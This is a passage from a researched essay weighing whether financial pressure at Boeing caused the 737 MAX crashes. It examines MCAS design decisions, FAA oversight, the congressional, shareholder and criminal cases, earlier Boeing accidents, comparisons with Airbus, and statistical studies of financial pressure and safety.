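| Indonesia's accident investigators, October 2019 | Explain the Lion Air crash | Flight recorders, maintenance records, certification documents | Nine contributing factors, including the single sensor, manuals that left out MCAS and a miscalibrated part |
| Ethiopia's accident investigators, December 2022 | Explain the Ethiopian Airlines crash | Flight recorders, wreckage | Repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after a false sensor reading |
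| NTSB, September 2019 and later comments | Assist both investigations and advise the FAA | Both investigations, Boeing's safety assessments | Boeing's assumptions about pilots overlooked the effect of several alarms at once; Ethiopia's investigators left out evidence about the sensor and crew |
| Joint Authorities Technical Review, October 2019 | Review how the FAA approved the MAX's flight controls | FAA and Boeing documents and staff | Information about MCAS reached the FAA in fragments |
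| Inspector general of the US Department of Transportation, June 2020 | Establish what the FAA did and when | FAA and Boeing documents and staff | Boeing presented MCAS as a change to an existing system |
| Democratic staff of the House transportation committee, September 2020 | Investigate the design, development and certification of the MAX | About 600,000 pages of records, two dozen formal interviews | Faulty assumptions by engineers, a lack of openness by managers and poor oversight by the FAA |

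Accident investigators try to prevent future accidents, and under international rules they don't assign blame. They had little reason to ask about Boeing's share price, so the lack of findings about it isn't evidence that it did or didn't play a role.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could ask broader questions. In an 18-month investigation, its staff interviewed Keith Leverkuhn, who had run the MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer. They had more trouble with the government, and 17 months after asking for the FAA's records, they still couldn't find out how much of the search was finished. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate's commerce committee, complained of similar problems.

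### The goal of avoiding simulator training

Teal told the House committee's staff that avoiding simulator training for pilots was a "design objective" of the MAX. Boeing wanted pilots moving from the 737 NG to need no more than 16 hours of computer-based training.

Southwest's contract, signed in December 2011, required Boeing to discount each aircraft by $1 million if it missed that objective. By early 2017 the airline had 200 firm orders and options on another 191 aircraft, so the discount would have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million. Moody's, a credit-rating agency, estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the discount would have taken about 7% to 8% of its profit on Southwest's aircraft.

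Boeing could have absorbed that. It probably had more to lose with other airlines, because in July 2014 it announced that 737 NG pilots would not need a simulator course to fly the MAX. The FAA did not approve this, even provisionally, until August 2016. Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, warned colleagues in 2015 that a simulator requirement would be "unrecoverable" for some customers, because there were too few simulators.

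Forkner pursued the objective with airlines as well as regulators. In 2017 some foreign carriers asked about simulator sessions for their pilots, and he talked at least one of them out of using them. That December he told a colleague, "I save this company a sick amount of $$$$."

Boeing had legitimate reasons to spare pilots from retraining. Airlines wanted it, and an aircraft that handles like a familiar one may be safer. But the objective also led managers to judge safety equipment by its effect on training. In 2013 an engineer proposed adding synthetic airspeed, which Boeing had already fitted to the 787. This system estimates the aircraft's speed from other data, so that pilots can tell when an instrument is wrong. Managers rejected it because of the cost and because it might have led to simulator training. It might have helped the two crews recognise a bad sensor, although it wouldn't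 by itself have stopped MCAS.

Boeing also won an FAA exception that let it leave out a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first. Every other Boeing airliner family has one, but Boeing argued that installing one on the 737 would be impractical and expensive.

### One sensor and a more powerful MCAS

In November 2012 Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots would respond if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. One test pilot took more than ten seconds to react and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes pilots will react within four seconds. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four of its authorized representatives knew about it. The House committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. Boeing said it had not been required to share those documents.

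The committee's staff treated this test as a damning secret. It was certainly a warning, but it also seemed to support Boeing's assumption, because the same internal documents give a typical reaction time of about four seconds. The mistake was to rely on a typical reaction when a slow one could destroy the aircraft. Boeing later acknowledged to the FAA that, before certification, it had not tested a false MCAS activation together with the other warnings a bad sensor would set off. Those warnings would probably have slowed pilots down.

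In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim, an older function that also moves the stabilizer. According to the minutes, they feared that calling it new might bring a "greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed to the plan.

In December 2015 an authorized representative asked whether the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor could affect MCAS. Boeing still delivered the aircraft with MCAS using only one sensor at a time. The committee did not suggest in its main findings that Boeing did this to save money.

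Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46, a refuelling aircraft it makes for the US Air Force. That version uses at least two sensors, moves the stabilizer only once per activation and has limited power to push the nose down. The pilot can override it by pulling back on the stick. So some people at Boeing knew how to limit the system, but the company didn't build these limits into the MAX.

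MCAS on the MAX originally worked only at higher speeds and could tilt the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016 Leverkuhn and Teal approved a version that could also act at low speed and tilt the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. Boeing had a valid engineering reason for the change, since the MAX had to meet the FAA's rules on stalls, but it did not redo its analysis of what would happen if the more powerful system failed.

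A few hours after the approval, Forkner asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official agreed without knowing about the change. The committee's staff couldn't establish whether Forkner knew about it.

That June, MCAS worked against a pilot's attempts to trim the aircraft during a test flight. An adviser to the authorized representatives asked what would happen if the sensor reading was wrong, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it wasn't, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up with the stabilizer far out of position, as later happened to both crews.

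Neither reply, as the committee quotes it, mentions cost or schedule. These engineers got wrong answers to the right questions, which could happen at a company under no financial pressure. Pressure may have made people quicker to accept the answers, but the emails don't prove it.

Teal told the committee's staff that when he approved the more powerful MCAS, he didn't know that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, although he didn't supervise any of them: "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me". Many large companies separate programme managers from engineering departments in a similar way. At Boeing, this separation allowed a chief project engineer to approve a flight-control system without understanding how it might fail.

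### Schedule and cost

Managers kept a clock in a conference room counting down to the aircraft's first power-up and first flight. Leverkuhn called the clock an "excitement generator" and said one of the programme's mantras was "the value of a day". Engineers told journalists they were producing drawings at about twice the normal pace, according to Larcker and Tayan.

After the first flight in 2016, Boeing gave Teal restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, rewarding an easily measured goal like this can draw effort away from goals that are harder to measure.

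The House committee also found that in 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours of regression testing on the MAX's avionics, which meant fewer hours repeating earlier tests of the plane's electronic systems to check that changes hadn't broken anything. Boeing considered cutting another 3,000 hours of flight-test support and 8,000 hours in an engineering simulator.

Stein's model predicts cuts of this kind, but the committee didn't show that the lost testing hours would have exposed the faults in MCAS. Boeing bought back no shares in 2012, so it wasn't cutting tests that year to pay for buybacks.

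### What the FAA didn't notice

By November 2016, four months before certifying the MAX, the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It first kept two safety analyses relevant to MCAS for its own engineers, but handed both to Boeing in the final months. It rejected one because some information needed correcting, and at the same time gave Boeing authority to approve the corrected version.

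The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded that disconnected groups within the FAA had each received only partial information about MCAS. The team believed that if the agency's engineers had fully understood the system, they would probably have written an issue paper, a document that examines an unusual feature in depth. The FAA wrote 88 issue papers on the MAX, but none specifically on MCAS. The team thought that such a paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevators.

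Boeing denies that it hid the more powerful version. It told the House committee that it had informed the FAA many times that MCAS now worked at low speeds, and that FAA staff had observed it during test flights. The committee's staff accepted that some communications mentioned the wider range. But the international team found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans to describe the change. Apparently, some people at the FAA had seen the new version operate, while the official who approved removing MCAS from the manual knew nothing about the change.

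The clearest failure of delegated certification involved the alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed. Boeing discovered in August 2017 that the alert didn't work on most of the fleet. An authorized representative agreed to put off the repair until 2020, when Boeing planned to update the software for a new version of the MAX. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert, and Lion Air's manual still described it as working. The FAA's acting head later said that safety rules didn't require the alert, but that Boeing had to provide it because it was part of the approved design.

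In December 2018, after the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix to MCAS the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In January 2019 Boeing proposed that pilots should only have to read about MCAS. The FAA began an internal review the same month but never finished the draft, which found that Boeing had broken none of the certification rules.

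That draft is a problem for Friedman's argument that companies can pursue profit as long as they follow the rules and don't deceive anyone. It suggests that a planemaker could satisfy the FAA's reviewers with a design in which one faulty sensor could make the plane counteract its pilots' inputs. Boeing later admitted that it had also deceived the agency.

### The merger and the buybacks in the House report

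The committee's staff gave about two pages to the theory that Boeing's troubles began with the merger. They quoted Stonecipher, cited a news article for the claim that profit had displaced engineering, and took their buyback figures from Lazonick and Sakinç. They also relied on current and former employees who had contacted the committee and who remembered an "engineer's paradise" that slowly gave way to executives concerned with cost and schedule. Their memories match what Grunberg and Moore heard in interviews, but unhappy employees are the most likely to contact an investigation.

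The passage cites no internal Boeing documents. If the staff had found an email weighing the MAX's test budget against buybacks or the share price, they would presumably have quoted it. But they may not have had the relevant records, because boards and finance chiefs decide on buybacks, and most of the records the staff describe came from engineers and programme managers.

Peter DeFazio, the Democratic chairman of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, said Boeing had been under pressure "to compete with Airbus and deliver profits for Wall Street" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, press release, 2020). His staff thoroughly documented the competition with Airbus but offered far less evidence of pressure to deliver profits.

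Republicans on the committee did not join the report. Their senior member, Sam Graves, called it partisan and wanted Congress to act on the advice of aviation experts instead. Boeing responded that it had cooperated fully, learned hard lessons from the accidents and made changes.

The staff's politics probably affected what they emphasized, as with the ten-second test, more than the basic facts, which come mostly from Boeing's own documents. Both parties also supported the law Congress passed in December 2020 to tighten aircraft certification.

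### The shareholders' case in Delaware

Shareholders obtained better evidence about Boeing's board than Congress did. Some shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf in Delaware, where Boeing is incorporated. Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor their company's most serious risks.

In September 2021 a judge, Morgan Zurn, allowed the shareholders' main claim to proceed. Citing board minutes and other internal papers, the shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board didn't discuss it regularly and that employees' safety complaints had no established way of reaching the directors. Zurn held that these allegations, if true, would mean that the directors had failed in their duty. The case never went to trial, so the court didn't decide whether the allegations were true, but the board's own records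 are strong evidence for them.

The directors settled without admitting wrongdoing, and their insurers paid Boeing a sum reported as either $225 million or $237.5 million. The company also agreed to add a director with aviation or safety experience.

The Delaware case supports the second link, that authority moved away from engineering, because it suggests that the board had procedures for overseeing the company's finances but none for overseeing the safety of its aircraft. It doesn't show that this gap was new, since the court didn't compare this board with the one before 1997. Nor does it show that shareholders wanted the board to operate this way, since those who sued argued that neglecting safety had cost the company a great deal of money.

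### The criminal case

In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. Prosecutors alleged that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS, according to the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). Boeing admitted responsibility. In return, the department agreed to postpone the prosecution and eventually drop it if Boeing met certain terms.

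The agreement was worth about $2.5 billion, but only $243.6 million of that was a criminal penalty. Boeing also had to set aside $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families. Prosecutors said in the agreement that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not facilitated it.

Prosecutors tried Forkner, one of the two employees, for fraud, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022. His central defence was that he was a scapegoat for a wider failure of Boeing's corporate culture, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). The acquittal doesn't prove him right, because juries don't give reasons and may only doubt that a defendant meant to deceive. But Reed O'Connor, the judge in both his case and Boeing's, later wrote that the charge against Boeing and the facts it had admitted were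 also aimed at its corporate culture. That is hard to reconcile with the prosecutors' statement in 2021, and Boeing has never faced a trial that could settle the matter.

In October 2022, O'Connor came closer to ruling on the cause of the crashes. He held that Boeing's conspiracy had directly and proximately harmed the victims' relatives who brought the claim, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. The ruling supports the fourth link, that Boeing's decisions caused the crashes, but it concerns what Boeing told the FAA, not why MCAS relied on one sensor.

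In May 2024 the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud. In July Boeing agreed to plead guilty. O'Connor rejected the deal in December, partly because it would have let Boeing veto the government's choice of an independent monitor.

A year after declaring the breach, the department agreed not to prosecute Boeing. In return, Boeing accepted a $1.1 billion package that included a fine, money for the families and spending on compliance. Boeing would have no independent monitor and could choose its own compliance consultant.

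O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, although he wrote that the agreement did not secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe. He also called the government's fear of losing at trial "unserious", since Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession. But he concluded that the law didn't let him refuse a dismissal merely because he thought the prosecutors had misjudged the public interest.

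The families were divided over the agreement. A lawyer for those who opposed it wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) that the dismissal was clearly against the public interest and promised a quick appeal. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit rejected the appeal in March 2026. It held that prosecutors had consulted the families properly, and that the law on victims' rights gave it no power to review the dismissal itself. In May it refused to rehear the case.

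The agreement's $444.5 million fund for the families was about to start paying out in September 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*). An equal split would be about $1.28 million for each of the 346 victims.

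## Comparisons that test the explanation: the older Boeing, Airbus and other causes

Most versions of the financialization explanation rely on a contrast with an earlier, better Boeing. Hopkins (2025), for instance, describes Boeing as a symbol of engineering excellence that began to put shareholder returns ahead of passenger safety. The contrast matters most for the fifth link, the claim that a differently run Boeing would have avoided the crashes. Boeing was run differently before 1997, and in the 1960s it faced a choice much like the one it faced in 2011.

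### The first 737 and its rudder

The original 737 was also a hurried response to a competitor. According to The Seattle Times' *Safety at issue* (1996), Boeing's board launched it in 1965 over the company president's objections, because Douglas Aircraft was selling a new 100-seat jet, the DC-9. Boeing was two years behind. Its designers shortened the fuselage of the existing 727 and reused much of its control system.

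The 727's rudder, the hinged panel on the tail fin that swings the nose left or right, was in two sections, so if one moved by itself, the pilot could counter it with the other. Boeing gave the 737 one large panel and essentially one control unit. Douglas had fitted the DC-9's single-panel rudder with a limiter that kept it from moving more than a few degrees on its own in flight, but Boeing left this out. To satisfy the FAA, Boeing submitted an analysis that put the odds of an uncommanded full swing at one in a billion.

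In March 1991 United Airlines Flight 585, a Boeing 737, crashed near Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people on board. In September 1994 USAir Flight 427, also a 737, crashed near Pittsburgh, killing 132. An Eastwind Airlines crew nearly lost a third 737 in June 1996. The NTSB eventually concluded that the same rudder fault had most likely caused all three events. A hydraulic valve contained two slides. If the outer one jammed, the inner one could travel too far, and the rudder would then move opposite to the pilot's command.

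The 737 had flown 92 million hours by 1999, according to the NTSB, so these events were very rare. But if Boeing's estimate meant one failure per billion flight hours, three in 92 million hours is more than 30 times that rate.

Boeing's behaviour during the investigation is harder to excuse than the original mistake. From March 1995 it argued that one of the USAir pilots had probably pressed the wrong pedal or had a seizure. The Seattle Times (1996) reported that a Boeing psychologist compared the supposed error to a helicopter pilot's childhood habit of steering a sled with his feet. Boeing's resistance delayed the NTSB's safety recommendations by 19 months.

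For almost 30 years, Boeing had also wrongly told pilots that they could correct a full rudder swing at speeds as low as 160 knots by turning the control wheel the other way. This worked so well in the simulator that the NTSB's chairman, who wasn't a pilot, recovered easily. Boeing then persuaded the NTSB to run flight tests, hoping to show that turbulence had upset the USAir crew. The Seattle Times' *Safety agencies struggle over 737* (1996) reports that the tests instead showed that the wheel had too little effect below about 190 knots, the speed at which the USAir aircraft rolled over.

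In November 1996 Boeing reversed its position and developed a rudder limiter for the 2,700 aircraft in service (Acohido, 1996, *Boeing devising limiter for 737 rudder moves*). It still didn't accept the NTSB's explanation. In its 1997 submission, summarised in AVweb's *USAir 427*, Boeing said there was too little evidence to name a cause.

All this happened when few people accused Boeing of caring too much about money. McMillan's *The Transformation of Boeing from Technological Leadership to Financial Engineering and Decline* quotes Jerry Useem, who wrote in Fortune in 2000 that Boeing had always been "less a business than an association of engineers". Yet Boeing rushed out an adapted design, left out a safeguard that its competitor used, overestimated what pilots could do and then blamed them. Its motive for resisting was also partly financial, because admitting a defect could have cost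 it hundreds of millions of dollars in damages. Economists expect liability to make companies more careful before an accident, but afterwards it also gives them a reason to deny that anything is wrong.

Two differences favour the old Boeing. The rudder fault was extremely hard to find, because a jam could clear itself and leave no mark, whereas anyone who asked what a bad sensor would do to MCAS could have worked out the answer. Boeing also improved on the 737's rudder in its next twin-engine jets, the 757, 767 and 777, which use several control units. But it gave MCAS on the MAX fewer protections than the KC-46 already had.

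### Two accidents with the 747

Boeing's widely admired 747 also suffered from poor workmanship and slow corrections. Japan Airlines Flight 123 crashed in August 1985 and killed 520 people, more than both MAX accidents together. Seven years earlier, a Boeing team had repaired the dome that seals the rear of the cabin. At one joint they fitted a plate in two pieces, so a single row of rivets carried a load meant for two. The metal cracked a little more with each flight until the dome burst and the escaping air wrecked the tail. Boeing acknowledged the faulty repair within weeks.

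In February 1989 a cargo door opened on United Airlines Flight 811, a 747 climbing out of Honolulu, and nine passengers were swept out of the cabin. After a door on a Pan Am 747 partly opened in 1987, the FAA had ordered stronger locks but given airlines up to two years to fit them, and United had not yet done so on this aircraft. US investigators criticised both Boeing and the FAA for acting too slowly after the first incident. Similarly, the MAX kept flying after the Lion Air crash because Boeing and the FAA thought they had time.

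These cases considerably weaken the fifth link. An engineering-led Boeing might well have made some of the mistakes that led to the MAX crashes. But the cases don't show that Boeing's aims stayed the same after 1997, and Stonecipher's words are good evidence that they changed.

### What accident rates can and can't show

Accident rates would seem to offer a more systematic comparison.

| Aircraft | Period | Crashes per million flights |
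|---|---|---|
| All passenger jets | to 1996 | 1.83 |
| Older 737 models | to 1996 | 1.21 |
| Newer 737 models | to 1996 | 0.51 |
| 737 NG | since 1997 | about 0.1 |
| 737 MAX | May 2017 to March 2019 | 3 to 4 |

The figures up to 1996 come from The Seattle Times. The NG's rate is rounded, covers only fatal accidents, and is based on Boeing's yearly accident statistics. The MAX's rate is based on an assumed 500,000 to 650,000 flights before the grounding.

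Bad luck is a poor explanation for the MAX's crash rate. If the MAX had been as safe as the NG, the chance of two or more crashes in that many flights would have been about 0.2% at most. Even at the 1996 rate for newer 737s, the chance would have been about 4%. But the two crashes had the same cause, so they are evidence of one bad design rather than two independent failures of Boeing's engineering.

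Boeing built almost all of its 737 NGs after the merger, while its managers were pursuing higher margins and buying back shares, yet the NG became the safest 737 up to that time. This suggests that shareholder-value management did not quickly make everything Boeing built unsafe, although Boeing had designed the NG before the merger.

The falling accident rates before the MAX also don't show that Boeing's engineering was improving. Yackee and Haeder (2019) note that deaths in air accidents worldwide fell from almost 2,000 a year in the 1990s to 840 a year from 2010 to 2018. MIT Sloan's *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (2024) attributes the long-run gains in safety to better engines, cockpit instruments, pilot training, air traffic control and regulation, among other things. With these improvements, a planemaker could have had fewer crashes even if its own work had become somewhat worse.

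A fairer test would compare Boeing and Airbus models of the same age, flown by similar airlines, and count only accidents that the planemaker caused. Such accidents are so rare that one design error can dominate the result, as it does with the MAX.

### Airbus in the same market

Airbus had the same customers as Boeing and much the same deadlines, but different owners. It is an imperfect control because its shares also trade publicly, but the governments that hold large stakes in it care about jobs and technology as well as dividends.

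Airbus, which had patient government shareholders, chose to put new engines on an existing aircraft rather than design a new one before Boeing did, so Boeing's similar choice is weak evidence of shareholder-value management. For the launch of the MAX, this weakens the third link, that financial aims altered design decisions.

The same choice was much easier for Airbus. Larcker and Tayan explain that the A320 was designed two decades after the 737 and sat higher off the ground, so larger engines fitted without major changes. Boeing could have lengthened the 737's landing gear, but the gear attaches to the wings and folds into the fuselage, so Boeing would have had to redesign those too, and pilots would have needed more training.

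The A320 also has fly-by-wire controls, in which the pilot's stick sends signals to computers that move the control surfaces. Airbus can therefore adjust how a new version handles in software that already governs the whole aircraft. The A320 normally compares readings from three angle-of-attack sensors. The 737 still uses cables and hydraulics, so Boeing had to add a separate function that moved the stabilizer. According to an excerpt from Robison's *Flying Blind* published by WTTW, a Chicago broadcaster, the 737 is also the only large airliner without an electronic checklist, which leaves it more vulnerable to mistakes by a confused crew.

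Airbus wanted to limit retraining just as much as Boeing did. It has long marketed the similarity of its cockpits to airlines, and pilots move from the older A320 to the A320neo with little extra training. Boeing's promise of limited retraining was riskier because keeping it required more hidden changes to the aircraft.

Airbus aircraft have also had dangerous sensor faults, despite carrying more sensors. In October 2008, one unit on a Qantas A330 sent false angle-of-attack data, and the flight computers twice pitched the nose down, injuring more than 100 people. In November 2014, two of the three sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze in the same position. The computers rejected the correct reading from the third, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew regained control. These faults resemble the one on the MAX. Both crews landed safely, but the design was not the only reason.

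Airbus has had serious management failures too, so having governments as shareholders evidently doesn't guarantee competence or honesty. Its factories in France and Germany used incompatible versions of the same design software for the A380, its largest airliner. The wiring didn't fit, and the aircraft was about two years late. In January 2020 Airbus agreed to pay about €3.6 billion to settle bribery investigations in France, Britain and the United States.

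Airbus's response to a more recent fault looks better than Boeing's in 2018. A JetBlue A320 suddenly pitched down in October 2025, and within about a month Airbus had told airlines to correct a flight-control computer on some 6,000 aircraft before flying them again. That was quick, although most of the aircraft only needed to go back to older software. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Boeing, because by 2025 every planemaker had seen what happened to the MAX.

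### Pilots and airlines

Some people think Boeing's management has received too much of the blame. William Langewiesche, a journalist and former professional pilot, argued in the New York Times Magazine in September 2019 that the crews of both crashed MAX planes had failed at basic flying. A stabilizer that moves by itself is a known emergency, and pilots can stop it with two switches. Langewiesche blamed fast-growing airlines that hired pilots who could follow routines but couldn't cope when the routines failed. Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House transportation committee, also argued that American-trained pilots would have handled the emergency.

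A Lion Air crew saved the same aircraft a day earlier, which is good evidence for this view. Airline standards also matter a great deal. US airlines, which fly many Boeings, had no passenger deaths in 10 of the last 15 years, according to *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026). Bauranov credits a system in which one operator's failure leads to changes for everyone.

Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an Airbus on the Hudson River in 2009, replied to Langewiesche that the 737 MAX emergency hadn't looked like a runaway stabilizer, but had begun with confusing warnings about speed and altitude. Communications of the ACM adds that Boeing relied on pilots as the backup for MCAS without telling them how it worked.

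The rudder accidents should also make people wary of this argument. The USAir pilots were American and had flown 737s for more than 6,900 hours between them. Boeing blamed them anyway, using a simulator that made the emergency look easier than it was.

Better pilots might have saved one or both MAX flights, which qualifies the fourth link, that Boeing's decisions caused the crashes. But pilot skill can't explain why the aircraft needed saving. A planemaker that sells to airlines worldwide has to design for the pilots those airlines employ, and Boeing had talked at least one foreign carrier out of giving its pilots more training.

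### Weak regulation

A competent regulator would have caught the reliance on a single sensor regardless of Boeing's motives. A statement submitted to the Senate Commerce Committee went further, arguing that weak enforcement gave Boeing a reason to break the rules. The FAA had not made the company correct violations discovered after certification, so Boeing was "essentially rewarded for not developing a compliant design".

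But the FAA was deferential long before the merger. It accepted Boeing's one-in-a-billion estimate in 1967. In 1996 it accepted new Boeing reports that called a full rudder swing "extremely improbable", and its head of aircraft certification refused to release them, telling The Seattle Times that the average person couldn't understand them. Because the FAA was deferential both before and after the merger, its deference can't by itself explain why Boeing would have become less safe, although the later transfer of authority over certification engineers to Boeing may have made the problem of deference worse.

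Regulation and financial pressure are also compatible explanations, since weak oversight is most dangerous when a company can gain from it. The statement to the Senate committee blamed both the FAA's oversight and Boeing's incentives, which it said had fostered a culture that eliminated layers of protection.

### Ordinary error in a complicated machine

Boeing's engineers may simply have made a mistake. Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* (1999) that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems, and that extra safeguards can create new ways to fail. MCAS fits this fairly well, since Boeing added it to meet a safety rule. *The Boeing 737 MAX 8 Crashes* notes that the software did exactly what its requirements specified, but the requirements were wrong.

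John Downer, a sociologist of technology at the University of Bristol, offers a way to separate unavoidable errors from avoidable ones. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) starts from the puzzle that airliners are more reliable than anyone can prove in advance. Regulators often want a critical system to fail less than once in a billion hours, but a single test unit would have to run without failing for more than 114,000 years to show that. Engineers therefore rely on duplication. If one part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given period, the chance that two such parts both fail is 1 in 100 million, if they fail independently. Engineers can't fully test that independence, as the Lufthansa flight with two frozen sensors showed.

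In Downer's view, planemakers achieve such reliability by learning from accidents and by changing their designs slowly, so that old lessons still apply. Some flaws will always escape tests that engineers had good reason to trust, and Downer calls the accidents they cause "rational accidents". The rudder crashes come close to this description, but the MAX crashes don't. Downer's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* attributes them to avoidable design shortcomings.

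His book *Rational Accidents* (2024) also explains why commercial incentives usually favour safety in aviation. Planemakers build many nearly identical aircraft, which fly so often that a serious flaw will probably emerge while customers are still ordering them. Brookings' *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority* describes a similar argument, that crashes tend to happen soon and thorough investigations make it clear who is responsible. It adds that such concerns didn't appear to stop Boeing from cutting corners on the MAX.

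Downer explains the failure by arguing that reliability depends on expensive judgments that no rule can fully specify. For example, regulators examine a new design more closely than a light modification, but can't define exactly what counts as light. Managers have to be willing to pay for tiny improvements in safety that they can't justify with numbers. A company that demands a financial case for everything will gradually stop making these improvements.

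This is probably the best argument for the financialization explanation, but it is awkward for critics who wanted a clean-sheet aircraft, because Downer's reasoning suggests that changing a proven design is normally safer than designing a new one. Boeing's error would then be presenting MCAS as part of a familiar design when it was a new and powerful function. Larcker and Tayan quote an engineer who described pressure to treat any change to the MAX as minor.

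However, Downer may be too kind to the old Boeing. He writes that aviation's success required companies to accept findings of fault, but Boeing resisted such findings about the rudder for years. He also treats a simple assembly mistake, such as missing bolts, as a sign of unusual decline, but the misplaced rivets in the Japan Airlines repair were just as simple a mistake.

### Competition or financial pressure

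Competition is the most serious rival explanation. According to Larcker and Tayan, Boeing sold about seven in ten airliners in the early 1990s but won fewer than half of new orders by the end of the decade. Airbus announced more than 1,200 orders for the A320neo in 2011 alone. In 1965, five years before Friedman's essay, Boeing launched the first 737, hurriedly adapting an old aircraft to catch up with a competitor. This suggests that it would have responded to such pressure in the same way without a doctrine of shareholder value.

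Competition creates a deadline, but it doesn't determine what a company sacrifices to meet it. In 1990 Boeing responded to Airbus by launching the 777, an entirely new design. Boeing had also talked for years about replacing the 737, and competition did not force it to reach 2011 without a replacement ready.

Competition and shareholder pressure can be told apart when a decision affects something airlines notice. Competition gives a planemaker reason to spend money on lower fuel consumption or faster delivery, while shareholders who want cash now would rather it spent less. Boeing's large buybacks therefore look like a response to shareholders, since a company worried only about Airbus would have put more of that money into its next aircraft. But the buybacks began after Boeing had chosen the MAX. The decision to launch the MAX and the promise that its pilots would not need simulator training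 look much more like responses to competition.

Airlines can't easily see how thoroughly an engineer has analysed a possible failure. In work of this kind, including the decisions about MCAS, competition from Airbus and pressure from Wall Street both encourage managers to save time and money. Even a complete set of Boeing's emails might not show which was responsible, because an engineer rushing to meet a deadline doesn't need to know the reason for it. A better test would be a company under financial pressure that has no competitors to catch up with, such as a monopoly utility.

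These comparisons do little to weaken the evidence that Boeing's aims and priorities changed, but they undermine the claim that the crashes would not have happened without that change. Shareholder-value management may well have made a disaster more likely, by leaving Boeing without a new aircraft and by making unprofitable precautions harder to defend. However, an engineering-led Boeing that was losing its best customers to Airbus could also have built something quite like the MAX.

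## Statistical studies of financial pressure and safety across many firms

Researchers have studied large numbers of airlines, factories and mines, and many find that financial pressure is associated with worse safety. But they measure several kinds of pressure. The kind with the most evidence is a shortage of cash, and Boeing was not short of cash from 2013 to 2018.

### Shortage of cash

Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) compared accidents at 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 with each airline's operating margin the year before (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue). An airline with a margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a fairly typical difference, had 7.4% fewer accidents. For an average airline in the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42.

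Good managers might make an airline both safe and profitable, which would produce this pattern even if money had no effect on safety. Rose tested for this by comparing each airline only with its own average, and the link between profit and safety became stronger. But the largest airlines showed no clear link. Rose suggested that they may find it easier to raise money, or that the FAA may supervise them more tightly. Boeing is probably more like these large airlines than a small, struggling carrier. The estimates are also imprecise, because the average airline had only about four accidents every three years, most of them not fatal.

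Workplace injuries are common enough to give researchers plenty of data. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) used government injury records from 25,380 US workplaces belonging to 2,251 companies. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets, injuries the following year were 5.6% higher than average. Injury rates were related to a company's debt in the previous two years but not to its debt in later years, so the injuries are unlikely to have caused the debt.

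Badly run companies might still both borrow too much and injure more workers. In an ideal experiment, researchers would give cash to half the companies at random and see whether their workplaces became safer. Cohn and Wardlaw used a change in tax law that came fairly close to this:

1. They found a windfall that had nothing to do with safety. US companies normally paid 35% tax on foreign profits they brought home. In 2004 Congress let them do so once at 5.25%, and they brought back $312 billion.
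2. They picked out workplaces whose parent company had made foreign profits from 2001 to 2003. Other companies had nothing to bring home.
3. They matched each of these workplaces with a similar one whose parent had no foreign profits.
4. They compared how injury rates changed in the two groups between 2002–2003 and 2005–2006. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as safer machinery, cancels out.

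In the table below, the injury rates are invented, but the difference between the two changes is the one Cohn and Wardlaw estimated.

| Injuries per 100,000 hours worked | 2002–2003 | 2005–2006 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent company had foreign profits | 2.50 | 2.34 | −0.16 |
| Parent company had none | 2.50 | 2.40 | −0.10 |
| Estimated effect of the windfall | | | −0.06 |

This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that injury rates in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the windfall. Nobody can observe that directly, but the rates had followed almost identical paths before the law changed.

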